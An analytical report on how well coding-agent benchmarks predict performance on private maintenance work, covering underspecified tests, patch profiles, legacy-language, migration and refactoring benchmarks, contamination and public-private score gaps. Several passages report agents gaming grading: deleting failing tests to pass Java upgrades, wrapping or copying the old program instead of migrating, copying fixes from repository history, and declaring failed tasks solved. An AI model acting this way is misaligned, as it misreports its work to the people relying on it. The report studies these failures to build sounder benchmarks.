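OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the repositories partly so that they could check whether the code settles what an instruction leaves open. If nearby code or the repository's conventions settle it, a hidden test can fairly enforce the answer, because finding it is part of the job. The test is faulty when nothing available to the agent being tested settles the question, which OpenAI calls "true underspecification".

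Suppose the start-up turns its own history into a benchmark, and one task is to add discounts on whole invoices. The engineer who knew about the partner wrote the gold patch, which spreads each discount over the invoice lines and rounds the tax on each line. The hidden tests include two invoices for three items at £10.33, one with a £3.00 discount.

| Invoice | Tax rounded by line (expected) | Tax rounded by invoice |
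|---|---|---|
| No discount | 3 × £2.07 = £6.21 | £6.20 |
| £3.00 off, so £9.33 per line | 3 × £1.87 = £5.61 | £5.60 |

The test without a discount is fair because the old code already produces £6.21, nobody asked for that to change, and an agent could find the figure by running the code. It is a pass-to-pass test, and the agent in the earlier example would have failed it.

The discounted invoice is harder to classify. The service has always rounded by line, so an agent could reasonably treat this as a convention and extend it to discounts. That would make the test a 2 on Aggarwal and Hu's scale, the score for details a careful reader would infer from an existing pattern. But British tax rules allow either method, and nothing in the repository explains the choice. A competent developer might calculate tax on the whole invoice because the discount applies to the whole invoice. The test would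 then be a 3, because it accepts only one of several valid choices.

A comment in the code saying that the partner checks each line would make the test clearly fair. If the partner also required the whole discount to come off the most expensive line, but that rule appeared only in the partner's own program, a test of the rule would clearly be faulty as a measure of an agent working alone from the repository. The rule would still be real, and the partner would hold payments that broke it. An agent that noticed the problem and asked somebody would be doing good work, but the SWE-bench format provides nobody to ask.

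Auditors who look for overspecified tests can easily remove fair ones too. Aggarwal and Hu's judges do not see the repository. They can recognise a general convention, such as which type of error Python programs normally raise, but they cannot discover that one company rounds by line. In validation they wrongly flagged only 4% of sound tasks, but each of the sound tasks had been resolved by at least 90% of leading submissions. The 4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the judges would treat tasks in which the code shows what is required but most agents miss it, and those are the tasks most like bespoke work.

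Dan and colleagues added unstated requirements to the instructions without exempting behaviour that nearby code implies, so their repairs also removed the need to infer that behaviour. They examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions, and every configuration had failed 18 of these in the original version. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solved 15. Some of those tasks had been impossible, and others may only have required careful reading.

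When Deng and colleagues withheld the requirements and the list of names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the fall to tests that reject valid alternatives. Such tests must explain much of the fall, since no agent can guess an arbitrary function name, but the agents may also have missed requirements that they could have found in the code. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Engineers who know a repository could do so by marking which requirements the code implies and withholding only those.

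How much this matters for a forecast depends on how common each kind of task is. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, with these invented figures:

| What settles the requirements | Tasks | Share the agent resolves |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | 70 | 95% |
| Nearby code | 20 | 50% |
| Nothing in the repository | 10 | 0% |

The agent scores 76.5% on the full set. If auditors remove only the ten impossible tasks, it scores 85%, which is the right figure for work that the repository makes possible. If they remove every task with an incomplete instruction, it scores 95%. It would also score 95% if they completed those instructions instead and the agent then did as well on those tasks as on the others. On a bespoke system where the three kinds of task made up 40%, 40% and 20% of the work, the same agent would complete only 58%.

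OpenAI concludes that experienced developers should write new, purpose-built benchmarks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes one with short instructions. Practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 public projects. The median request is 148 words long, although the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Nearly half of the tasks come with extra patches that the grader must classify correctly, including alternative solutions and lazy ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3%, but Pigott chose the tasks for their difficulty, so this score is not comparable with those on SWE-Bench Pro.

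*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish the hidden requirements its tests assume. OpenAI has not released its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check how it distinguished fair ambiguity from a fault. Publishing the requirements and testing the grader on alternative patches would both expose arbitrary names and exact strings that the tests require, but neither can replace knowledge of the system. Someone who wrote the discount task without knowing about the partner might well supply rounding by invoice as an alternative correct solution, then wrongly change the test that rejected it.

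## Which kinds of change the benchmarks contain

A benchmark with clear instructions and fair tests can still be a poor guide to how an agent will perform on the billing service if few of its tasks resemble the changes the start-up makes. Task labels don't help much, because "bug fix" covers both correcting an error message in one file and repairing a calculation that half the program uses.

*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) instead measures the gold patch, using a Spread-Novelty-Centrality profile. Spread is how widely the patch is distributed over files and directories. Novelty is the balance between the code it adds and the code it removes. Centrality covers the dependencies, recent history and complexity of the code it touches.

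### The profile of a small patch

One measure of spread is normalised entropy. For a patch that touches *n* files, let pₖ be the share of all added and deleted lines that are in file *k*. Then

H = −(1/log₂ n) × Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where the sum runs over the *n* files. The value is 1 when the files have equal shares and close to 0 when nearly all the changes are in one of them. A patch to a single file scores 0 by definition.

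Novelty is a simple ratio:

Novelty = lines added / (lines added + lines deleted)

Fan-in, one of the measures of centrality, concerns modules, which are files of code that other files can import and use. If in(M) is the number of modules that import module M, then

FanIn = Σ in(M) over the modules the patch modifies / Σ in(M) over all modules in the repository

Suppose a developer adds discounts to the billing service with the following patch, and the import counts of all the service's modules total 65. The figures are invented.

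| File | Lines added | Lines deleted | Share of changed lines | Modules that import it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoice.py` | 14 | 6 | 1/2 | 4 |
| `tax.py` | 6 | 4 | 1/4 | 9 |
| `discount.py` (new) | 10 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

- Normalised entropy: the sum is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 2) = 1.5 bits. Dividing by log₂ 3, which is about 1.58, gives 0.95.
- Novelty: 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75.
- Fan-in: (4 + 9 + 0) / 65 = 0.20.

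The patch is spread almost evenly over its files, is mostly additions, and touches modules that account for a fifth of the service's internal imports.

The profile has four other measures. Radius is the share of the repository's directories that contain the changed files, counting parent directories. Fan-out is like fan-in but counts the modules that the changed ones import. Churn is the share of commits in the previous 180 days that touched any of the changed files. Mass is the share of the repository's code, weighted by complexity, that is in the functions the patch modifies.

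A patch that edits two files equally has an entropy of 1, and so does one that edits ten files equally. A new comment raises Novelty as much as a new line of code does. For the billing service, the most serious gap is that fan-in counts only imports inside the repository, so the partner's program, which depends on `tax.py`, adds nothing to that file's score. A patch that switched the rounding method by replacing one line of `tax.py` would have an entropy of 0, a Novelty of 0.5 and a fan-in of 0.14, and a reader could not tell from those figures that it could hold up payments. Shayanfar and colleagues acknowledge that the profile leaves out domain knowledge and any dependency that is not an import.

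### The same label, different work

Shayanfar and colleagues calculated the profile for 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite consist mainly of bug fixes, while FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench consist mainly of new features. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three axes. The two bug-fixing benchmarks differed on all three, although their builders used similar procedures.

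Task selection explains some of these differences. FeatBench takes only pull requests that modify existing functions without adding or deleting any, and its Novelty scores are close to those of SWE-Gym Lite. FeatureBench removes at least 100 lines of working code for each task and asks the agent to restore what is missing. Its gold patches are therefore almost all additions, and about a third of their lines are comments and documentation. Both benchmarks carry the label "feature", but a team that mostly changes existing behaviour would probably learn more from FeatBench.

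The researchers then ran six agents on every task, 14,922 runs in total. Three used Claude models in Claude Code and three used Qwen models in Qwen Code. For all six, the runs that resolved their tasks tended to involve changes that were less spread out and in less central code than the runs that failed. The associations were modest, ranging from 0.14 to 0.35 across all the measures and agents on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1.

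Novelty followed a different pattern, with resolved runs relatively common at both extremes and failed runs relatively common in the middle, among patches that mix additions with deletions. Shayanfar and colleagues suggest that such patches may require an agent to adapt existing behaviour, but their data can't separate that explanation from other differences between the tasks. If the explanation is correct, this is the most relevant finding for maintenance.

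The same doubt applies to spread and centrality, because the analysis pools all five benchmarks and more than half of the tasks come from FEA-Bench. For example, most gold patches in SWE-bench Verified touch a single file, and human reviewers also screened its tasks for clarity. If agents did well there because the instructions were clear, the pooled data would link low spread with success even if spread made no difference within any benchmark. The results give a company a reason to examine how central its own changes are, but it can't use them to estimate how often agents will succeed on those changes.

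### Starting from an empty workspace

Greenfield benchmarks such as ProjDevBench, NL2Repo-Bench, MirrorCode and Vibe Code Bench are at one extreme of the profile, because nearly every line the agent writes is an addition and Novelty is close to 1. In an empty repository, fan-in is undefined because there are no imports and the formula divides zero by zero.

Such tasks exercise skills that a small fix hardly needs, such as choosing a program's structure and keeping its parts consistent as it grows. But there is no earlier design for the agent to misunderstand, and nobody yet relies on what the code does, so an agent could excel at these tasks and still break the billing service when asked to change it.

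Comparing scores on the two kinds of benchmark can't settle whether existing code is harder, because benchmarks also differ in the size of their tasks, the detail of their instructions, their time limits and the models their builders tested. Many builders also discard easy tasks. The grading method alone can change a score almost fourfold. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), agents had to move whole repositories to a different technology. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, attempted 20 tasks once each, and different ways of grading those attempts give four very different scores.

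| Way of scoring the same 20 runs | Result |
|---|---|
| Average share of behavioural checks passed | 92.8% |
| Runs that passed every behavioural check | 60% |
| The benchmark's own score, out of 100 | 47.0 |
| Runs that passed all three stages of grading | 25% |

If a greenfield benchmark reported the first kind of figure and a maintenance benchmark reported the last, greenfield work would look far easier even if the agent had done equally well on both.

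A fair comparison would change only the starting workspace. Nobody seems to have run one, but *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested 13 agents in the same scaffold on 26 tasks, each a series of 5 to 15 requests about one program. (A later section covers the effects of working through a series.) Construction tasks start from an empty or lightly prepared project, and migration tasks start from existing legacy code.

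Shen and colleagues report that agents generally score lower on migration tasks, but they don't publish scores by starting workspace. The closest substitute is their scores by type of work, which cover only 13 construction tasks and 5 migration tasks. The score is the average percentage of a task's requests that an agent completes, in at least one of four attempts, without breaking earlier requirements that still apply. The 13 agents averaged 25.3 on construction and 23.3 on migration, with seven scoring lower on migration and six scoring higher. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.8 on construction and 32.3 on migration, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.4 and 47.9.

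With five migration tasks, a two-point difference means very little. The tasks also differ in both content and starting point, and Shen and colleagues warn against treating the workspace as an independent variable. We still don't know whether existing code is in itself harder for agents. More is known about particular kinds of work that old systems require, although most of the scores below come from models that newer ones have surpassed.

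### Old languages

Banks and insurers still run programs in languages that few new programmers learn, such as COBOL. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) contains hundreds of tasks in such languages. COBOL accounts for 46% of them and Java 7 for 32%; the rest use BASIC, Fortran, an early version of C, or assembly language. The agent has to fix, extend or translate a program, and hidden tests grade the result.

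The three work for Factory, a company that sells coding agents. Factory's own agent, Droid, scored highest in the April 2026 results on the company's *Legacy Bench* page, at 42.5%, using GPT-5.3 Codex. Factory ran four models both in Droid and in the model developer's own scaffold, and Droid scored 0.6 to 3.1 points higher with all four. Outsiders can't easily check these results, because only ten of the tasks are public.

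The main failure is an error that produces no warning. A Java program that goes wrong often stops and reports where, so the agent can fix it and try again, but a COBOL program with a badly defined number field may run normally and print a plausible wrong figure. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which also made the totals wrong, yet 24 of the 29 tests passed. Tchourakov and colleagues report that the agent treated the task as solved in 97% of failures.

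They also point out that the same models score above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but that comparison has all the problems just described. Comparisons within the benchmark are better evidence. Of the 44 tasks that no model solved, 31 (70%) were in COBOL, well above COBOL's share of the benchmark. Agents succeeded about twice as often at fixing bugs as at writing new functions, and about twice as often at writing new functions as at translating code into another language. They did better at translating Fortran into C++ than at writing new Fortran, which suggests that reading the old language was not the main obstacle.

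A task in an old language reproduces only some features of an old system. The benchmark only approximates the mainframe software that many COBOL programs depend on. Each task also comes with a written instruction, whereas a developer working on a real payroll system might first have to find out that the deduction should be $125.

### New versions and frameworks

Much maintenance keeps a program's behaviour the same while changing the technology under it. A common case is upgrading to a newer version of the same language. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on upgrading 228 public projects that work with Java 8 but fail to build with Java 17. A migration succeeds if the project compiles, all the original tests pass, and test coverage (the share of lines that the tests run) falls by no more than five percentage points. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, upgraded 52.3%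 of the projects to Java 17.

The coverage rule guards against agents that make the build succeed by deleting a test that fails after the upgrade, or even the part of the program that causes the failure. May and colleagues examined 50 attempts and found that every fall in coverage of more than five points came from this kind of cheating. Many smaller falls did too, but the researchers could not reliably distinguish these from honest restructuring, so 52.3% may be somewhat too high.

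This grading method needs good tests, and few projects have them. Of 1,214 candidate projects whose coverage the researchers could measure, only 284 had tests that ran at least half of the code. The benchmark therefore covers the best-tested quarter of the candidates, where upgrades are probably safest. A company whose old system has few tests will probably get less warning when something breaks.

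Changing frameworks is a bigger job. A framework is ready-made code that handles routine work, such as receiving web requests and storing data, and the application is organised around it. *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) contains 34 business applications, each written by experts in three Java frameworks (Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus). Moving each application from each framework to each of the others gives 204 tasks. The grader compiles the agent's version, starts it, and tests it through its web pages and other external interfaces. The tests first had to accept all three human versions, so they are unlikely to reject a correct solution just because its design is unexpected.

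The best agent passed 15.3% of the tests on small applications, which each isolate one part of a business system. The best result on whole applications was 12.2%. Across all agents, only one migration passed all its tests.

Most often, the code looked finished but did not behave correctly. For whole applications, 87% of the versions that Claude Code produced with Claude Opus 4.6 compiled and 40% started, but they passed only 12% of the tests. One reason is that a framework does a lot of work that does not appear in the application's code. In one example, three lines of Spring code for fetching data became 14 lines in Jakarta EE, along with database queries and configuration files that Spring had made unnecessary. The agent has to reproduce behaviour that nobody at the company wrote, much as the agent in the billing example had to preserve an unwritten rule.

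### Changes that run through a repository

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 170 refactorings from the history of 70 public projects in seven languages. The refactorings do not cover whole repositories, but their gold patches change 11.5 source files on average, whereas 86% of those in SWE-bench Verified change only one. Experts rewrote the instructions to state every requirement, and tests grade the result. GPT-5.2 had the best score, resolving 41.2% of the tasks in the OpenHands scaffold but only 21.8% in a simpler one.

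Agents usually found and edited the central files but missed some of the other places that needed the change. About 90% of the gold patches changed 20 files or fewer, while 90% of the patches from the two agents that Shi and colleagues analysed changed about ten or fewer. Shayanfar and colleagues also found that, in ordinary fixes and features, failed patches were smaller than the gold patch more often than successful ones were. But a patch can be smaller than the original and still pass, as many did on FeatureBench.

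Size matters even more when an agent has to translate an entire program. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on translating 21 public programs into other languages, for example a C++ accounting program into Go. The agent starts with an empty target directory, as in a greenfield task, but the old program defines exactly what the new one must do. Hidden tests give both versions the same commands or web requests.

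The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, passed 48.2% of the tests on average. The four agents tested averaged 91.3% on programs with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, 66.9% on those with 10,000 to 50,000, and 15.3% on larger ones. The 91.3% comes from only three programs, but the drop is too large to be explained by which programs were chosen. On large programs, agents tended to stop early. One wrote 1,059 lines to replace a website generator of 122,000 lines. Agents typically implemented 10 to 12 of the more than 52 commands in a task manager.

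Li and colleagues did not prohibit shortcuts in an early trial, and one agent, Codex CLI, passed 99.5% of the tests. For five of the trial's ten programs, it wrote a thin wrapper that ran the old program. For two more, it used an outside library or copied in someone else's project. The final instructions ban these methods.

### How a copy of the old program passes the tests

The wrappers worked because of how people test migrations. In SWE-bench, at least one test fails on the old code, so an agent that does nothing fails the task. A migration is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, so people usually check it with characterisation tests, which require the new program to give the same outputs as the old one. The old program and any copy of it will therefore pass every such test, however many are added. Hong and colleagues call this weakness "Blindness".

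The 20 tasks include rewriting a C library in Rust, moving a web application to another framework and replacing a program's build tools. Agents had between 6 and 30 hours for each task. Before considering any behavioural tests, the graders carry out a migration audit to check whether the new technology has really replaced the old.

The audit uses a separate list of questions for each repository. Agents had to rewrite cmark, a C program that converts formatted text, in Rust. Its eight questions include whether the build still compiles any C, whether it links any ready-made copy of the old program, and whether the Rust code does the actual work. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new source code and answers each question three times, citing evidence for any failure. The majority answer counts, and failing any question reduces the score for the whole task to zero. A renamed C file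 would fail the audit, as would a few lines of Rust that pass every request to the old C code.

Hong and colleagues did 520 runs with eight models at various effort settings. In 118 runs, the new program passed every behavioural check, but 30 of these failed the audit. A grader that used only tests would therefore have given full marks to 30 runs in which, according to the audit, the migration had not happened.

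Not all of the 30 were plain copies. Five were versions of cmark, including one by Claude Opus 5 that passed all 4,184 checks and seven of the eight audit questions. It was written in Rust, but it followed the C code almost statement by statement and managed memory by hand, in a mode that switches off some of Rust's safety guarantees. Since safety is the usual reason for moving from C to Rust, the judge model classified it as the old program in new syntax. It could also be called a real but bad migration, and where to draw the line is a matter of judgement. However, two outside researchers applied the same questions to 156 runs and agreed with the judge model on 140 of them. The model was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements.

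The most common failure, ahead of copying, was completing the migration but breaking some behaviour, often only slightly. This happened in 252 runs. Among the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, but only 26% passed all of them. Four models made the same single mistake when moving a website to another framework. They changed the address of its home page, which Hong and colleagues say would break existing bookmarks and links.

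The 88 runs that passed both the audit and the tests went to a third stage, in which six other agents each had an hour to find an input on which the old and new programs behaved differently. They found one for 60 of the runs, which left 28 accepted runs out of 520 and none on 13 of the 20 tasks. In one case, the old program accepted a comma as the decimal mark in a time and the new one did not. It is unknown whether anyone relies on that, so some of the 60 rejected runs might have been good enough in practice.

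This kind of search would work for part of the billing problem. If an agent ran the old and new versions of the service on a few hundred random invoices without discounts, it would almost certainly find one where the tax changed by a penny. It could not check invoices with discounts this way, because the old service has never calculated a discount.

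## Private codebases the model has not seen in training

Most of the benchmarks described so far use public code. A model may have been trained on that code and on the developers' discussion of the bug it has to fix. The billing service's code is private, so an agent working on it doesn't have this advantage.

### What a model can gain from public code

A model given a bug report about Django, the Python web framework that supplies more than a third of SWE-bench's tasks, could have three advantages from its training. It may have memorized the fix that Django's developers merged. If not, it may still have learned Django's codebase, for example that the code for database fields is in `django/db/models/fields`. Or it may have learned only Python, the common libraries and the usual ways of using them.

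A model can't have memorised the fix for a fresh bug report, because nobody had written it when the model's training ended. The model can still know the project, though, and only private code removes that advantage too. DeepSWE, a benchmark described by Epoch AI, has 113 new tasks on 91 public repositories. Its builders never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are unlikely to have memorised them, but models can still know the projects themselves.

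| Task | Remembers the solution | Knows the repository | Knows the public libraries and idioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old task, famous repository | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh task, famous repository | No | Yes | Yes |
| Task from a private repository | No | No | Mostly |

The last column reads "mostly" because private systems usually use public frameworks and libraries, but a model has no prior knowledge of internal functions such as the billing service's `round_line`. A score on private code that follows a popular framework may therefore overestimate how well the model would do at a company that wrote its own framework.

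Jarmak points out that a private task set can also lose its protection if its owner distributes it widely to vendors or uses it repeatedly during development. Developers who keep only the changes that raise the score fit their agent to the tasks, even if the model never trains on them.

### Experiments on memory

Early evidence in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) came from models that are now obsolete. The paper gave models an issue's text and the repository's name, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench. A second test deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked the models to write them again. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' versions matched the original on SWE-bench tasks, compared with at most 18% on other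 benchmarks.

The copied sequences suggest memorised code. The file test is harder to interpret, since a model that knows how scikit-learn is organised could name the right file for an issue it had never seen.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. They first had experts split each issue in SWE-bench Verified into pieces and reveal them to the model one at a time, starting with the most general. The model saw no code. After each round, the experts checked whether its answer contained details of the real fix that were not yet in the prompt. For every model, they found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% the model recalled part of the patch or its tests. The second figure is the better measure of remembered solutions, because the first also includes file and function names.

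They then disguised the repositories with a program that changed the names of files, classes and functions shown to the agent. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might appear as `LedgerSuite`. The program converted the agent's commands back to the original names before they ran. The full disguise also reworded the issue, reordered functions within files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Names from Python and outside libraries stayed the same. The disguise therefore weakened the first two advantages but not the third.

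| Model | Original repository | New names only | Full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

Gemini's 14.4-point drop is not comparable with the other models' drops, because Chen and colleagues tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, the new names lowered scores more than any other change. Rewording the issue made no difference to two of them and lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points.

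Disguising the code also made the agents take more actions. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 to 100 per task, and more than 80% of the extra actions were exploration of the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions on the disguised version and 37 on the original, yet submitted the same patch. A company may therefore pay more for each change to private code even where the agent succeeds just as often.

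One objection is that the new names might make the code harder for anyone to follow. `LedgerSuite` is a bad name for a set of database queries, whereas private code usually has meaningful names. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it resolved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because an effect could have been missed by chance in so few tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini resolved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise, and the same proportional drop on the newer tasks would be only four or five tasks. None of the models tested was among the strongest available in September 2026, so the effect on those could be smaller or larger.

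### The public-private gap

Another approach is to leave the code alone and compare scores on public and private tasks. Jarmak defines the gap for a model *m* as

gap(*m*) = score of *m* on public tasks − score of *m* on matched private tasks

where the scaffold, prompt, tools, limits and grading are the same for both sets. The important word is "matched", since any other difference between the sets also goes into the gap. Two invented cases show how large a gap can arise without any help from familiar code.

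- Language: an agent resolves 90% of Python tasks and 60% of TypeScript tasks, public or private. If the public set is half Python and half TypeScript and the private set is all TypeScript, it scores 75% and 60%, a gap of 15 points.
- Test quality: an agent resolves 75% of sound tasks in both sets, but the tests reject every correct solution on 5% of public tasks and 20% of private ones. It scores 71% and 60%, a gap of 11 points.

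Differences in difficulty between public and private tasks can exaggerate or hide the effect of memorisation. If the private tasks are easier, a model that has memorised many public solutions may show no gap between its scores on the two sets. Jarmak's list of features to match includes repository size, expected patch size, and how much searching the agent must do before it can edit anything. Similar averages are not enough, because the sets may still contain different mixtures of easy and hard tasks.

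Even when public and private tasks are well matched, the gap between a model's scores on them combines the effects of remembered solutions, familiarity with the repositories and developers' tuning on the public tasks. The gap also has to be measured separately for each model. Jarmak cites Zhang and colleagues (2024), who wrote a private counterpart to a school arithmetic benchmark. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on it, but many of the leading ones showed little sign of overfitting. For code, Prathifkumar and colleagues (2025) found that models did roughly three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on other popular Python projects. They did not establish that the issues were equally difficult, and Jarmak treats the figure as only an indication.

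### The start-ups' code in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro includes both public tasks and tasks from start-ups' private codebases, so results on the two can be compared. The main results appear to show a large gap, with Claude Sonnet 4 solving 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the private ones.

Most of that difference probably comes from the limits on the agents. According to a note that Deng and colleagues published with the benchmark's code, the runs for their paper had a budget of $2 and 50 turns per task, and they planned further runs with 250 turns and no cost limit. The 42.7% is from the longer runs. The private scores seem to be from the shorter ones, and when Deng and colleagues describe the drop on private code themselves, they compare Claude Opus 4.1's 17.8% with its 22.7% on public tasks under the tighter limits. The fairer comparison uses the tighter limits throughout, with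 these scores from Deng and colleagues:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

Sonnet 4's gap shrinks from 34 points to 8.5. GPT-5 also beats Sonnet 4 on both sets here, so the public tasks would have ranked the two models correctly, although the models looked equal in the longer runs.

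Deng and colleagues' company, Scale AI, runs a leaderboard with newer scores for their private tasks. The software vendor Morph copied the leaderboard in September 2026. Four models ran on both sets in the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent. The margins below are 95% intervals for the gap between the two scores, calculated from each score's published interval.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap in points |
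|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

The public ranking does seem misleading here. GPT-5.4 was seven points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on public tasks and almost four points behind on private ones. The private difference could be due to chance, but a company would have been wrong to expect the seven-point lead to carry over to private code. Larger gaps between the two leaderboards are suspect because several older private entries are the paper's original scores, while the public scores beside them come from the longer runs. Claude Opus 4.5's drop from 45.9% to 23.4% may have this problem.

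The typical gap of about ten points between public and private tasks doesn't show how much familiar code helps. Deng and colleagues built both sets by the same procedure, but they do not describe matching them on difficulty, language or test quality. OpenAI's audit for broken tasks covered only the public set. If the private tasks have more faults, grading errors account for part of the gap. A model could also pass a faulty public task from memory, but not a faulty private one. Deng and colleagues chose public projects with restrictive open-source licences to keep them out of commercial training data. If that worked, remembered code explains little of the gap, though a licence can only discourage developers from training on the code.

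Using private code also doesn't prevent an agent from finding the solution in the workspace. In March 2026, a user who ran mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 of Deng and colleagues' tasks reported that the agent had exploited the repository's saved history in 21% of them. The history contained the merged fix, so the agent could find and copy it. The maintainers of mini-swe-agent closed the report within a week, but Scale AI has not said which version produced its scores.

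### Real-SWE and the invoice-tax task

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of ten tasks on production code licensed from companies, including the makers of an events app with more than 200,000 users and a consumer finance platform. Eight models, each in a scaffold such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, attempted every task eight times, for 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest resolve rate, 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest, 16.2%. Specific Labs licenses private code for benchmarks, so it has an interest in showing that such code is hard, and an independent replication would be useful.

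One task comes from a service that has been issuing all its invoices without tax. Each business on the platform handles tax in its own way. Some set a rate themselves, some have the outside service TaxJar work out the tax from the buyer's address, and some charge none. Customers with an exemption never pay it. The agent has to make all of this work, and it also has to

- use TaxJar's test or live service, depending on the business's account;
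- report an address that TaxJar rejects without holding up the invoice;
- show both parties' VAT registrations on invoices within Europe;
- file each sale with TaxJar, under the invoice's number, once the invoice is settled.

This is much closer to the billing service than a bug in a public library is, because the right answer depends on other systems and on how each customer does business. Still, the instruction contains most of the rules, and Specific Labs requires that anything its grader checks be stated or reasonably discoverable. The partner's rounding rule would not qualify unless the agent had access to the partner's program. The model also still has its general knowledge of TaxJar and the TypeScript framework that the service uses, since both are public.

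Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* lists Fable 5.1, also in Claude Code, at 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The 60-point difference can't be attributed to private code alone, because the benchmarks differ in other ways. SWE-Bench Pro V2 has repaired instructions that state the requirements, whereas Specific Labs describes its own as slightly underspecified. The Real-SWE tasks can also involve several services at once, and with only ten tasks, the score depends heavily on which ones were chosen.

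### How much ten tasks can show

Fable 5.1's 38.8% is 31 successes in 80 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.388 × 0.612 / 80) = 0.054

or about 5 points. But eight runs of the invoice task are not eight independent pieces of evidence about company code. If the task is unusually hard for the agent, all eight runs will probably fail. With T tasks and R runs of each, the standard error is

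SE = √(σ²/T + w/(T × R))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true success rates between tasks, and w is the average variance between runs of the same task.

Suppose σ is 0.35, a plausible value between 0, which it would be if every task were equally hard, and about 0.49, which it would be if the agent always passed some tasks and always failed the rest. Differences between tasks alone then contribute 0.35/√10, or about 11 points, to the standard error. The total variance of a single run on a random task is 0.388 × 0.612 = 0.237, which leaves w = 0.237 − 0.35² = 0.115. Including w raises the standard error to nearly 12 points.

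| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 11.1 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 5.4 |
| 80 | 8 | 640 | 4.1 |

Running the same ten tasks more times barely reduces the error. Spreading the 80 runs over 80 tasks would halve it, but writing the 70 extra tasks would cost far more than rerunning an agent. Tasks from the same company may also resemble one another, which would make the error larger than the formula gives.

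With only ten tasks, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either way, from roughly 12% to 65%. Even the upper end of this wide range is far below 99%. If the ten tasks are a fair sample of demanding work at such companies, Fable 5.1 fails at a substantial share of that work, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro V2 doesn't reflect this. Another company can't tell from this result whether to expect 20% or 60% on its own changes.

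Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because all eight attempted the same tasks and a hard task lowers every model's score. Jarmak advises taking the difference between two models' scores on each task and calculating the standard error of those differences. If the ten differences here had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be about 8 points. Fable 5.1's 22.5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would then probably be real, while its 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be due to chance.

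Real-SWE cannot show that agents fail because the code is unfamiliar. Testing that would require comparing its results with those on similar tasks from public services, with equally brief instructions and equally strict tests. With ten tasks in each group and the same spread of difficulty, the difference in pass rates would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so even a true difference of 30 points could be mistaken for chance. Eighty tasks in each group, run once each, would reduce the standard error to about 8 points.

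## Project rules and local conventions

An agent working on private code also has to follow the maintainers' rules. A project rule is a requirement that the repository's own documents state; papers also call it a policy or a norm. A tacit convention is a rule that maintainers follow and expect but have not written down. How hard a rule is for an agent depends largely on where the agent could learn it. For the billing service's rounding rule, there are five possibilities:

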